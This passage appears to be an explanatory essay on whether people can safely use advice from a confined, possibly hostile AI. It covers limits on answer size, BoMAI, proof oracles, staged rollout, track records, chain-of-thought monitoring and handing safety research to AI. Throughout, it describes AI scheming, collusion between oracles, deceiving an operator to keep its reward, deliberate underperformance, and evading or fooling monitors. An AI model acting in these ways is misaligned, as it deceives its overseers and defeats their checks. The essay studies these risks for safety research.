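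A hostile AI uses its answer to select something harmful. Suppose it is choosing from a list of plans, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a disaster that the AI can see but officials can't. Officials picking at random would face a 1% risk, but the AI can pick a disastrous plan if the list contains even one.

| What the AI may return | Approximate bits | Chance that a disastrous answer is available |
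|---|---|---|
| One of 2 plans | 1 | 2% |
| One of 20 plans | 4.3 | 18% |
| One of 1,024 plans | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| Any plan of 1,000 words | 6,000 | Practically certain |

A short list of plans written by officials also limits the benefits, because the AI can't choose a plan better than the best one on the list. The AI may still help the officials a lot. If 19 of 20 plans would fail and one would work, an honest AI could save the country by identifying the one that works, which takes about 4.3 bits.

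Scoring the choice is harder. For an oracle that picks from a list of companies, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward based on how the chosen company's shares rank after a week. With 20 companies, the best earns 1, the third-best earns 17/19, and the worst earns 0. They warn against questions where naming an answer can make it come true, for example because investors rush to buy whatever the oracle names. For research projects, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random one, then comparing the results, by subjective judgement if necessary. A government can't do the same with the gas plan, because it can't try two plans in the same winter.

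Officials might also ask for a longer answer in pieces. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who are sure that 5 bits are safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. These people ask two oracles for 5 bits each. If they can't check the first half before getting the second, the oracles may each supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if its goals extend beyond the reward for its next answer. About 1,400 choices from lists of 20 could spell out a whole plan, so officials have to limit the total information they receive as well as the size of each answer.

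### A reward that ends when the door opens

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) let the AI write freely but try to remove any reason for it to influence the outside world. Their design, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the conversation ends and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining time.

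BoMAI chooses its words only to maximize its reward in the current conversation. That reward is already fixed by the time the door opens, and BoMAI can affect the outside world only after that, so taking over the world would not increase its reward.

This argument has a gap, because the computer stores the rewards in its memory. BoMAI might believe that the number in memory is what counts, and trick the operator into going outside and starting something that later changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI can't learn from experience whether this belief is wrong.

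Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favor descriptions of the world that use little memory during a conversation. A description can treat everything outside the room as frozen until the door opens, and update it afterwards. If outside events affect the current reward, however, the description has to include them during the conversation, which should take more memory.

They prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over to show it what to do, and that it needs the mentor less and less. They also prove that if the penalty on memory is severe enough, BoMAI will, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers like, eventually stop using descriptions in which its effects on the outside world could raise its current reward.

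The proofs rest on strong assumptions:

- **The truth is among BoMAI's hypotheses.** This requires it to consider so many descriptions of the whole world that nobody could ever run it. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable".
- **Dangerous descriptions take more memory.** An accurate description in which outside events affect the reward must need more memory than the true one.
- **Nobody has tampered with the computer.**

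A later paper on the design, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers some preliminary evidence for the assumption about memory. Across ten simulated control tasks, the successful AIs for larger environments mostly used larger neural networks. The proof needs a much stronger claim, and the paper doesn't present this result as conclusive.

The safety result also applies only eventually, and operators can't use it to determine when they have reached that point. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its reward long before it learned enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

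Suppose a minister takes the gas problem into the room. She has to score BoMAI's plan before she leaves, so her score can't depend on whether people are cold in January. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can recognize correctness. If their assumptions hold, it has no reason to plant a fault that will hurt the country later, which is a big improvement on a hostile adviser. But it also has no reason to fix a fault that the minister won't notice.

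A commenter on the design raised an extreme case. If an operator describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment, BoMAI does better by telling him no, because he would leave the room if it said yes.

Cohen and colleagues don't regard such deception as an existential danger, so they think operators can learn from it by trial and error. Operators who discover that a proposal was faulty return with a better understanding of the problem and ask for another proposal, then for the best argument that it will fail. This could work for a cancer researcher, who loses a few months if an experiment fails. It would work badly for the gas plan, which the government can try only once, and worse for advice on releasing a superintelligence.

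The 2021 paper suggests two ways to favor correct answers over convincing ones. In one, two AIs debate in the sealed room, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the operator estimates the probability of some event after each conversation, and BoMAI is scored on the accuracy of that estimate instead of receiving a reward from the operator. For an estimate of 90%, BoMAI scores the logarithm of 0.9 if the event happens and the logarithm of 0.1, which is much lower, if it doesn't.

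This second version would suit a minister who wants to know whether her own plan will leave the storage empty by March. BoMAI would try to tell her whatever most improved her forecast. It still wouldn't aim to write her a good plan, and its score would depend on which events people had thought to ask about.

### The Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle

The Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle is the strictest of the designs that limit what the AI may say. It is named after Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. Writers on AI risk introduce it through an argument between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who doubts that this would be both safe and useful.

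Alice first proposes sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and one radio link for its answers. Bob replies that the currents in its circuits also produce radio waves, which the AI might learn to control. Alice then puts it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the person reading its answers. She decides not to tell it about humans, but he thinks it could deduce a great deal about them from its own code.

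So Alice limits the answers to a few bits. Bob points out that the AI could also send information through the timing of its replies, so she fixes the timing. He then asks what use a few bits could be. Alice says she would ask which of two policies gives the world a better way out of the danger from AI. Bob says she can't trust the answer, because the AI could choose whichever policy is more likely to lead to a future hostile AI that it can cooperate with.

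Alice's last design removes that choice. People write down a theorem in advance, and the AI sends a proof to a simple checking program. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and a thermite charge then destroys it. Nobody reads the proof. The AI can't get a 1 for something unprovable, so it can only withhold a proof it could have given.

Bob agrees that this might work, but says the oracle is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that the oracle could take mathematics further than humans would in 200 years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but thinks MIRI's own research would have gained a week or a month. Its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need but not whether it is true. Most of their work is thinking of the theorems.

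Alice then offers to let the AI suggest theorems, perhaps with an outline of a framework for building a safe AI. Bob objects that the AI could hide a trap in the framework and then prove something true about the framework. Letting the AI choose what to prove gives it many ways to influence how people build the next AI.

The government would have the same trouble with a plan. It could ask whether a given schedule of gas deliveries meets a given list of conditions, and trust an answer of 1. But someone has to write the schedule and the conditions, and if the AI writes them, the ministers are again reading a plan by an untrusted author.

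Bob's verdict of "useless" is too broad for most purposes. He judges the oracle by whether it could save the world from hostile AI, but a mathematician or chip designer would be happy with much less. His estimate for MIRI also reflects only one group's way of working, and other alignment researchers may have more theorems to prove.

### Getting a whole answer out in single bits

A checker that reports only 1 or 0 can reveal much more than whether a theorem is provable. Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* compares a confined AI to a hostile genie in a bottle and shows how the genie's owner could get a complete solution from it without letting it choose the solution.

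Suppose engineers want a design that passes an automatic test, and each design is a string of four binary digits. Only 0110 and 1011 pass. The engineers ask whether any passing design begins with 0, and the AI proves it by privately showing one to the checker. They ask about 00 and get no proof, then about 01 and get one. Continuing this way, they reach 0110, the first passing design in numerical order. Numerical order determines which design they get, so the AI can't pick the one with a hidden trap.

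Christiano says a cleverer method can extract a proof a trillion symbols long with only about 80 questions. He also warns that even a solution nobody chose can be harmful, because most cancer cures that pass some test might also kill everyone.

A worse problem with the scheme is that an AI that prefers 1011 can pretend it found no passing design beginning with 0. Christiano planned to use a new AI for each question and punish any that failed to find an answer. A reader objected that separate AIs might coordinate by predicting one another, without exchanging messages. Christiano later added a note saying that the scheme doesn't work at all.

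*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list, proposes a repair that makes the AI prove its negative answers too. The method is an interactive proof, in which a checker asks questions that the AI can't predict. For example, suppose two balls look identical to a color-blind man, but his friend says that one is red and the other green. He hides the balls behind his back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If they were the same color, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. So 20 correct answers in a row convince him that the colors differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

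A similar method, with more complicated mathematics, lets an AI convince a checker that no passing design begins with 0. Engineers can then require a proof for every yes and every no, so the AI can no longer steer them to 1011 by withholding 0110. If it gives neither proof, they know they have no answer.

The AI can still refuse to answer. It might help with every step of one project and fail at another, so that people gradually follow the path it prefers. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. Operators could give different AIs problems of varying estimated difficulty and look for suspicious failures, or commit in advance to which question they will ask after each result. But they may not know how difficult a problem is, and planning every question in advance would require them to do much of the thinking themselves.

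### What people could ask for

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* gives a fairly cautious list of uses for such an oracle. The oracle could probably prove theorems, design software and hardware to a specification, find security holes and break codes. It might also design microscopic machines, if someone could describe them and their chemistry mathematically. It could also search for AI designs that people can understand, but this would help only if researchers could define "understandable" precisely.

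*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* is much more ambitious. Its 20 suggestions include secure encryption, better AI chips, a chatbot that is provably helpful, harmless and honest, and a solution to alignment itself. But its oracle also translates loosely worded questions into formal ones, which Bob said people couldn't do. Readers made much the same complaint, and one said that finding the theorem would be the hard part of making money on the stock market.

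In that example, the proposal is to ask the AI for the trading program that would have earned the most on past data. A checker can confirm a proof that the program did well on that data, but the proof doesn't cover next year's prices, which matter to anyone trading with it.

The list's author replied that the list was meant only to refute the claim that such a system would not help at all, and estimated that two or three of the ideas were practical before superintelligence arrives. Those few are enough to show that a proof oracle has uses, but none of the 20 suggestions comes close to a formal version of "get us through the winter".

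A more modest proposal is to work on existing mathematical tools. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, recommend combining programs that calculate with programs that check proofs. They think the result could help verify parts of future AI systems, but warn that a larger AI might exploit faults in such a tool to give people answers that are hard to verify.

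### Whether a plan's safety can be a theorem

If people can't ask for the best plan in mathematical terms, they might let the AI write any plan and ask it to prove that the plan is safe. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, also by Christiano, describes an early version of this idea. A hostile AI would redesign itself inside a sealed box, and the box would release the result only if a machine could certify it as friendly. One critic thought people were very unlikely to learn to recognize a friendly AI made by a hostile one before they could build a friendly AI themselves.

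*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extends the demand for proof to actions in the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even an AI nobody understands can be required to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. No AI can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is, and one program for checking proofs is only 300 lines long. They also want hardware that cannot act without a valid proof, such as a DNA synthesizer that will not start until it has checked a proof that the order is safe.

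The checker can reject any plan that comes without a proof, so the impossibility result about harmful programs is not an obstacle here. It is harder to write down what "safe" means.

Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with properties that people can specify well, such as the impossibility of getting into a computer without valid credentials. Engineers have already proved important properties of a small operating system, and although this took enormous effort, AI could make such work much easier. But proving that a DNA synthesizer accepts only authorized orders is very different from proving that a new virus can't hurt anyone, because nobody has a mathematical description of the human body that could support the second proof.

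The gas plan lies somewhere between these cases. Suppose the country begins a 100-day winter with 900 million cubic meters of gas in storage. Ships deliver at least 10 million a day, and people use at most 18 million. The amount left at the end is then at least:

900 + (100 × 10) − (100 × 18) = 100 million cubic meters

A proof assistant would accept this as a theorem. But if the harbor freezes for 20 days, the country loses 200 million cubic meters of deliveries and ends up 100 million short. The theorem is still true, because it covers only winters when the ships keep arriving.

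Asking for a proof still helps the ministers. A written plan can leave out the harbor without anyone noticing, but the proof fails unless the AI states how much gas arrives each day. An official who sees that assumption can ask what might stop the ships. For a plan with hundreds of calculations, the proof also lets her skip the arithmetic and focus on the assumptions.

The ministers run into difficulty when they want to prove more than that the gas storage won't run dry. A plan could satisfy their theorem even if it had the government seize gas meant for another country or led to a war. They can add conditions against both, but then they have to define what counts as provoking a war and state how the neighbor will behave. If the AI assumes that the neighbor will back down by January, the proof can be valid without giving the ministers any new reason to believe that assumption. If they allow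 for everything the neighbor might do, the AI may be unable to prove that any plan is safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specification, with an AI helping to make sure it includes every property they want. People can probably check that help when the specification is for a lock on a computer. But for a national plan, the AI would be suggesting which harms to rule out and which assumptions to accept, so Bob's objection to letting it propose theorems would apply again.

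## Acting in small steps and judging the adviser instead of the advice

A government that can't prove a plan safe can carry out a small step of it, compare the result with what the AI predicted, and stop if the prediction was wrong. Or, instead of judging the plan, it can ask whether it has good reason to trust the AI that wrote it. Patients do much the same with a new medicine when they try it for a week to see how they feel, or take it because they trust their doctor.

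### The gas plan in stages

Suppose the ministers receive the gas plan in April. They ask the AI for a dated, measurable prediction for each step, and they put the steps they can undo first.

In May they pay a few factories to close for an afternoon and measure how much gas this saves. In June they unload one ship at a terminal they have rented under a contract they can cancel. They also start filling the storage, which contains 300 million cubic meters on 1 May and must contain 900 million by 1 October. That means adding about 3.9 million a day, so it should contain about 540 million on 1 July.

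On 1 July, the country's reserve holds only 420 million. If it keeps filling this slowly, the country will start the winter with about 600 million, a third less than it needs. The officials can't tell whether the AI lied, made a mistake or had bad luck, but they don't need to know that to act. With 92 days left, they can make up the shortfall by adding 5.2 million a day or switch to another plan.

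Staging works here because the officials can see an early sign of failure in the storage level, can reverse what they have done so far, and still have months before winter. It works less well if the AI picks the predictions, because a hostile AI would pick ones that come true whether or not the plan is good. For example, a ship unloading on time in June is no evidence about whether the harbor will freeze in February. The officials are safer if they choose the measurements themselves and pick ones that a bad plan would probably fail.

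Acting in stages also helps with plans that nobody can write out in advance. Nate Soares of MIRI has pointed out that an ambitious plan often branches like a tree instead of following a fixed sequence of steps. An AI might propose to build a laboratory, run some experiments and decide what to do next from the results. Someone who reads that proposal learns almost nothing about where it will lead. If people stop at each branch, they can at least review the next step. But they have to go back to the AI every time, which lets it choose more answers and shows it which of its earlier ones people accepted.

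### How long a stage has to last

Drug developers have the most carefully organized version of this method. Before they can sell a medicine in the United States, they usually take it through three phases of trials in people. The US Food and Drug Administration gives these rough figures:

| Phase | People in the trial | Usual length | Drugs that go on to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
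| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

At those rates, about one drug in 16 gets through all three phases. Developers also have to state beforehand what result would count as success.

A London drug trial in 2006 went wrong because its stages were too short. Doctors gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, starting a new man about every ten minutes. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. The first man fell ill about an hour later, after all six had received the drug. All six went into intensive care with failing organs, though they survived. If the doctors had waited a day between volunteers, they would probably have harmed only one.

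Each stage therefore has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. The ministers can learn about their storage in two months. But if a plan has five stages and its worst effect takes ten years to show, they would need 50 years to carry it out safely.

The early stages must also be able to reveal the fault. If two small stages each have an independent 60% chance of exposing it, it gets past both only 16% of the time, so it is usually found before full commitment. But a fault that appears only at full scale gets past both every time, and a hostile AI would have strong reason to choose that kind.

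### Plans with no small version

The ministers can test the terminal and the factories, but they can refuse the neighbor's demands only once.

Releasing a much stronger AI has the same difficulty on a larger scale. A developer can release it to 100 users and then to 10,000, which will catch many ordinary faults. But a scheming AI could behave well at both stages and then copy itself somewhere the developer can't reach.

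Some work can't practically be tried out first, even if the AI isn't scheming. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a developer that wants AIs to take over managing the risks from more powerful AI. Thousands of copies might work on this for months. The developer could test them on smaller projects but couldn't rehearse the full project even once. Some of the tasks, such as building a smarter AI or lobbying a government, are too risky or costly to try as a test.

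Redwood Research suggests that developers could hand over one subject at a time. For example, humans might keep making the strategic choices while AIs take over other research that humans can't check well. This limits what depends on the AIs at first, but the developer still has to trust them on the subjects it hands over.

### Bob's alibi

People often rely on what they know about where work came from to accept work they can't check. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, or judging work by how it was produced and by whom. Output-focused evaluation means examining the work itself. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or look into the reputations of the professors who wrote it and find out whether other physicists reviewed it.

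Most real judgements assess both the advice and the adviser. Carlsmith's example is a detective who asks Bob where he was on the night of a murder. Bob tells a long, detailed, consistent story, and the detective believes him. She is partly judging the story and partly judging Bob, because she doubts that he could invent so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could easily invent it, and the same story would be much weaker evidence that he was innocent.

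If a junior official wrote 300 pages on gas supplies in which every figure agreed with every other, a minister could reasonably conclude that he had done the work. She couldn't conclude this from a consistent report by a confined superintelligence, because it could make false figures agree too.

How strict a check needs to be can also depend on what the checker knows about the source. Carlsmith imagines an employer whose code review catches innocent mistakes but not deliberately hidden bugs. The review may be good enough if the employer has separate evidence that the programmer isn't hiding anything. Human researchers usually have such evidence about their colleagues, having worked with them for years, but they have much less about a new AI.

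Carlsmith suggests two ways to get evidence about answers that researchers can't check directly. The first is to study how an AI behaves as tasks get harder. If researchers can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train the AI on the first and see whether it stays reliable on the second. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on the third, unless it is deliberately behaving well on the problems it knows they can check. The second is to try to find out what the AI is thinking. If researchers could tell that it was honestly doing its best, they would have strong evidence for its answer without understanding the answer.

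### Three grounds for confidence in an AI

Soares asks a similar question about a developer who is about to launch an AI to perform a pivotal act. The developer believes that the launch has at least a 50% chance of going well. Soares sorts the possible reasons for that belief into three groups:

- **The output.** The developer has reviewed the AI's plan and is confident that it will work, whatever the AI wants.
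- **The reasoning.** The developer understands how the AI arrived at the plan well enough to know that it was looking only for good outcomes.
- **The precedent.** The AI has done many similar tasks, and the developer has already found and fixed the faults.

Soares doubts all three. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks people can't tell what a plan that ambitious would do. He also thinks they know very little about an AI's internal reasoning, because developers train AIs instead of designing their thoughts. As for precedent, he can't think of a pivotal act with a safe small version that people could practice on. An AI clever enough to perform the real act could probably tell when it was no longer practicing.

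Soares is least pessimistic about understanding the AI's reasoning, and he notes that many researchers are working on it. Some of their proposals combine it with precedent. These researchers would build an AI out of short pieces of human-like thought, test the pieces thoroughly, and trust the whole because they trust the pieces. Soares isn't sure that such a system could do the job, or that pieces that are safe separately would be safe together.

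Soares's pessimism depends on the size of the task. He assumes that the first such AIs could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and admits that he has no concrete picture of the slower transition many others expect. In a slower transition, developers would have more chances to build up precedents. A government that wants help with next winter's gas supply also has precedents that Soares's developer lacks, such as how well the AI forecast demand in previous winters, but it can't find a close precedent for the neighbor's response.

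### What 300 good answers prove

Suppose an adviser has given 300 good answers and no bad ones. If its true failure rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% if p is 1%, and lower if p is higher, so the officials can say with 95% confidence that the adviser fails no more than about 1% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after n successes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large.

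| Good answers, with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule applies only to questions like those in the record. If 297 of the 300 successful answers were about bus timetables and 3 were about national strategy, the officials can count only those 3 when judging the adviser on strategy. Three successes are too few for the rule to exclude the possibility that the adviser fails on most strategy questions.

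Judging an adviser by its record also requires knowing whether its past answers were good. Officials can check a forecast of last month's gas demand against meter readings. But if they count a policy as a success because it still looks sensible a year later, the record mainly shows how good the adviser is at producing policies that look sensible.

For an untrusted AI, the most important condition is that the adviser behaves the same way when the stakes rise. A patient schemer could give 300 honest answers while waiting for the one that matters, and its record would look the same as that of an honest adviser of equal ability. If the officials thought there was a 10% chance that the adviser was a patient schemer before the 300 answers, they should still think the chance is 10% afterwards.

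Current models often suspect that someone is testing them. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote down this suspicion. In one test they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. The figures show that a model can often tell a test from ordinary work, but not that the models behaved better when they were suspicious. Operators can avoid part of this problem by scoring real questions instead of special tests, but a capable AI can still tell that a question about war is more important than one about buses.

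### How AI forecasters compare with people

An AI can most easily build a good record in forecasting, because its predictions can be checked against what happens. The best model in the 2026 Kickstarter study beat managers and investors, but none of them were specialist forecasters.

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, are harder to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of predictions about future events, scored by the average squared error of the probability forecasts (the Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI scored 0.101. The institute projected that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If the trend has held, the two are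 now about level.

Such tests can produce hundreds of scored answers in a few months, so they are a good way to find out whether an honest AI is competent. If it is, a government might reasonably prefer the AI's forecast of gas prices to its own. But the forecaster in these tests usually can't influence the result, whereas an AI's forecast about its own plan may decide whether the ministers follow it. The ministers can learn little about how honest that forecast will be from the AI's scores on events it can't affect.

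### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues call this monitoring promising but possibly fragile. They accept that some misbehavior will still go unnoticed, and they urge developers to consider how their design decisions affect what monitors can see.

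Early in 2026, there was encouraging evidence that models had little control over their written reasoning. Researchers had tested this by, for example, asking models to work through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported success rates from 0.1% to 36.1%, with most below 10%. GPT-5.2 used a forbidden word, noticed the mistake, and then used the word four more times. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* called this limitation reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning will find it hard to keep a harmful plan out of the text.

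Six months later OpenAI reported that this had changed. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for such control, up from 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without the monitors catching it.

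OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and in its alignment tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The findings show that a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of good intentions than it was in March, but they don't show that Astra is hiding bad intentions.

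Part of the worry is about Astra's design, which lets the model run its calculations through some of the same internal layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the precedent alarmed them more than Astra's own reasoning. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

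OpenAI now expects the trend to continue. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models reason better without writing as they get better at predicting text, and with some changes in design. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, can give the model more control over what it writes. The earlier study found that one kind of reinforcement learning greatly reduced this control, so researchers don't yet understand the effect well. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also finds that several properties that help people monitor AI are weakening.

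Even a readable chain of thought can mislead its reader. Exame describes a simulation in which AISI used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained why, but the reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for each violation. OpenAI also hasn't said how many cases the comparison covered, so the result may not be typical, and other researchers have found situations in which seeing the reasoning helped.

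A confined AI's written reasoning is partly another answer that needs checking. A minister who reads it learns what the AI wrote before making its recommendation, which may differ from why the AI made it. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. Later work complicates this result, because a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it.

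Researchers could avoid relying on what the AI writes by examining its internal activity. Carlsmith thinks automated research might greatly improve the methods for doing this, though he isn't sure how far they can go. Even a tool that only ruled out certain kinds of active deception would help the minister, because her officials' checks work much better against honest mistakes than against deception.

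### The dispute over handing research to AI

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer proposed a plan that relies almost entirely on trusting the AI that gives the advice. He thinks human safety researchers should aim to build AIs that can safely replace them. A developer would hand over the research once the AIs were at least as capable and trustworthy as the human researchers. To test their ability, the developer could remove a year of safety research from an AI's training data and see whether the AI rediscovered the results. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish.

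He also argues that human approval will mean little by then. He imagines AIs completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day approving the results would have about three seconds for each.

Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI to tell them which are good. He imagined a foundation that is too relaxed about the danger from AI. Whenever it holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to someone who says the danger is even smaller than the foundation thought. If the foundation trained an AI on those judgements, the AI would learn to reassure the foundation.

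Clymer agreed that training an AI to repeat people's current opinions would fail. He wanted it to imitate how careful people improve their opinions over time. A developer might begin with an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher working for three months. Copies of it would build and check an imitation of the same researcher working for six months, which would help build a twelve-month version, and so on. Each AI would only have to judge a successor slightly more capable than itself. After seven doublings, the AI would imitate the researcher working for 32 years.

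Small errors could build up over the seven handovers. If each had an independent 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody later corrected, the chance of at least one such fault would be about 13%. Clymer accepted that errors might compound, but expected honest AIs to look for and fix them.

Yudkowsky compared the scheme to a chain of groups of people, each controlling a slightly cleverer group. He thought an AI able to imitate him would already be dangerous. Another critic pointed out that several people working for three months can't always replace one person who thinks for six, because some thoughts depend on earlier ones. Clymer conceded that this version was probably far from the best. He expected developers instead to train AIs mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then add some training on harder ones. His critics replied that he still needed a reason to think good behavior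 would carry over from the checkable tasks to the rest.

The most practical objection was that a developer who catches its AI scheming, and trains it until the warning signs disappear, may have removed the scheming or only taught the AI to hide it. Clymer suggested using one detection method for training and keeping another to check whether the training had worked. He agreed that this would be tricky. The second method would give the developer some evidence from a test the AI hadn't been trained to pass, though a capable schemer might fool both.

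Redwood Research takes a position close to Clymer's, but openly says that a rushed handover to AIs would be hugely risky and that it would much prefer more time. If developers can't get that time, it thinks the best remaining option is probably to hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than necessary. It hopes that AIs that start out wise and well aligned enough would then improve their successors. Most of this argument assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, but the main thing the operators of an untrusted AI don't know is whether it is scheming.

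### What confinement adds once people trust the adviser

If there is a 5% chance that the AI is hostile, and the ministers have decided to follow whatever it recommends, there is a 5% chance that they are following a hostile adviser. Running the AI in a sealed bunker instead of on the open internet doesn't lower that chance, because the ministers carry out its advice either way.

To reduce the risk from the advice, the ministers need better evidence about the AI or a way to reject bad answers. If they accept an answer because they trust the AI, their protection depends on the AI being trustworthy. Confinement adds little protection here, because it isn't what makes an honest AI's plan safe, and a hostile AI can do harm through a plan that the ministers carry out themselves.

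Defenders of confinement can reply that advice is only one way a hostile AI could do harm. An unconfined AI might also copy itself, break into other systems or interfere with the people investigating it. Confinement can limit all of that even if the ministers are wrong to trust the plan. It also lets them trust the AI in one role and not another. For example, they might follow its forecasts of gas demand for years without letting it operate pipelines.

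Confinement also gives people time. They can leave the plan unread for a year while researchers study the AI, repeat experiments on copies of it and develop better ways to examine its internal activity. If that work reduces the chance of hostility from 5% to 1%, the reduction is partly due to confinement, since an unconfined AI might have stopped the research.

The value of the year depends on what the researchers can learn in it. Another 300 good answers would not reveal a patient schemer, and the researchers may learn less from the AI's written reasoning with each new model. They would gain much more from a check that the AI can't pass just by behaving well. But the ministers may not have a year, because the gas storage is still filling too slowly.
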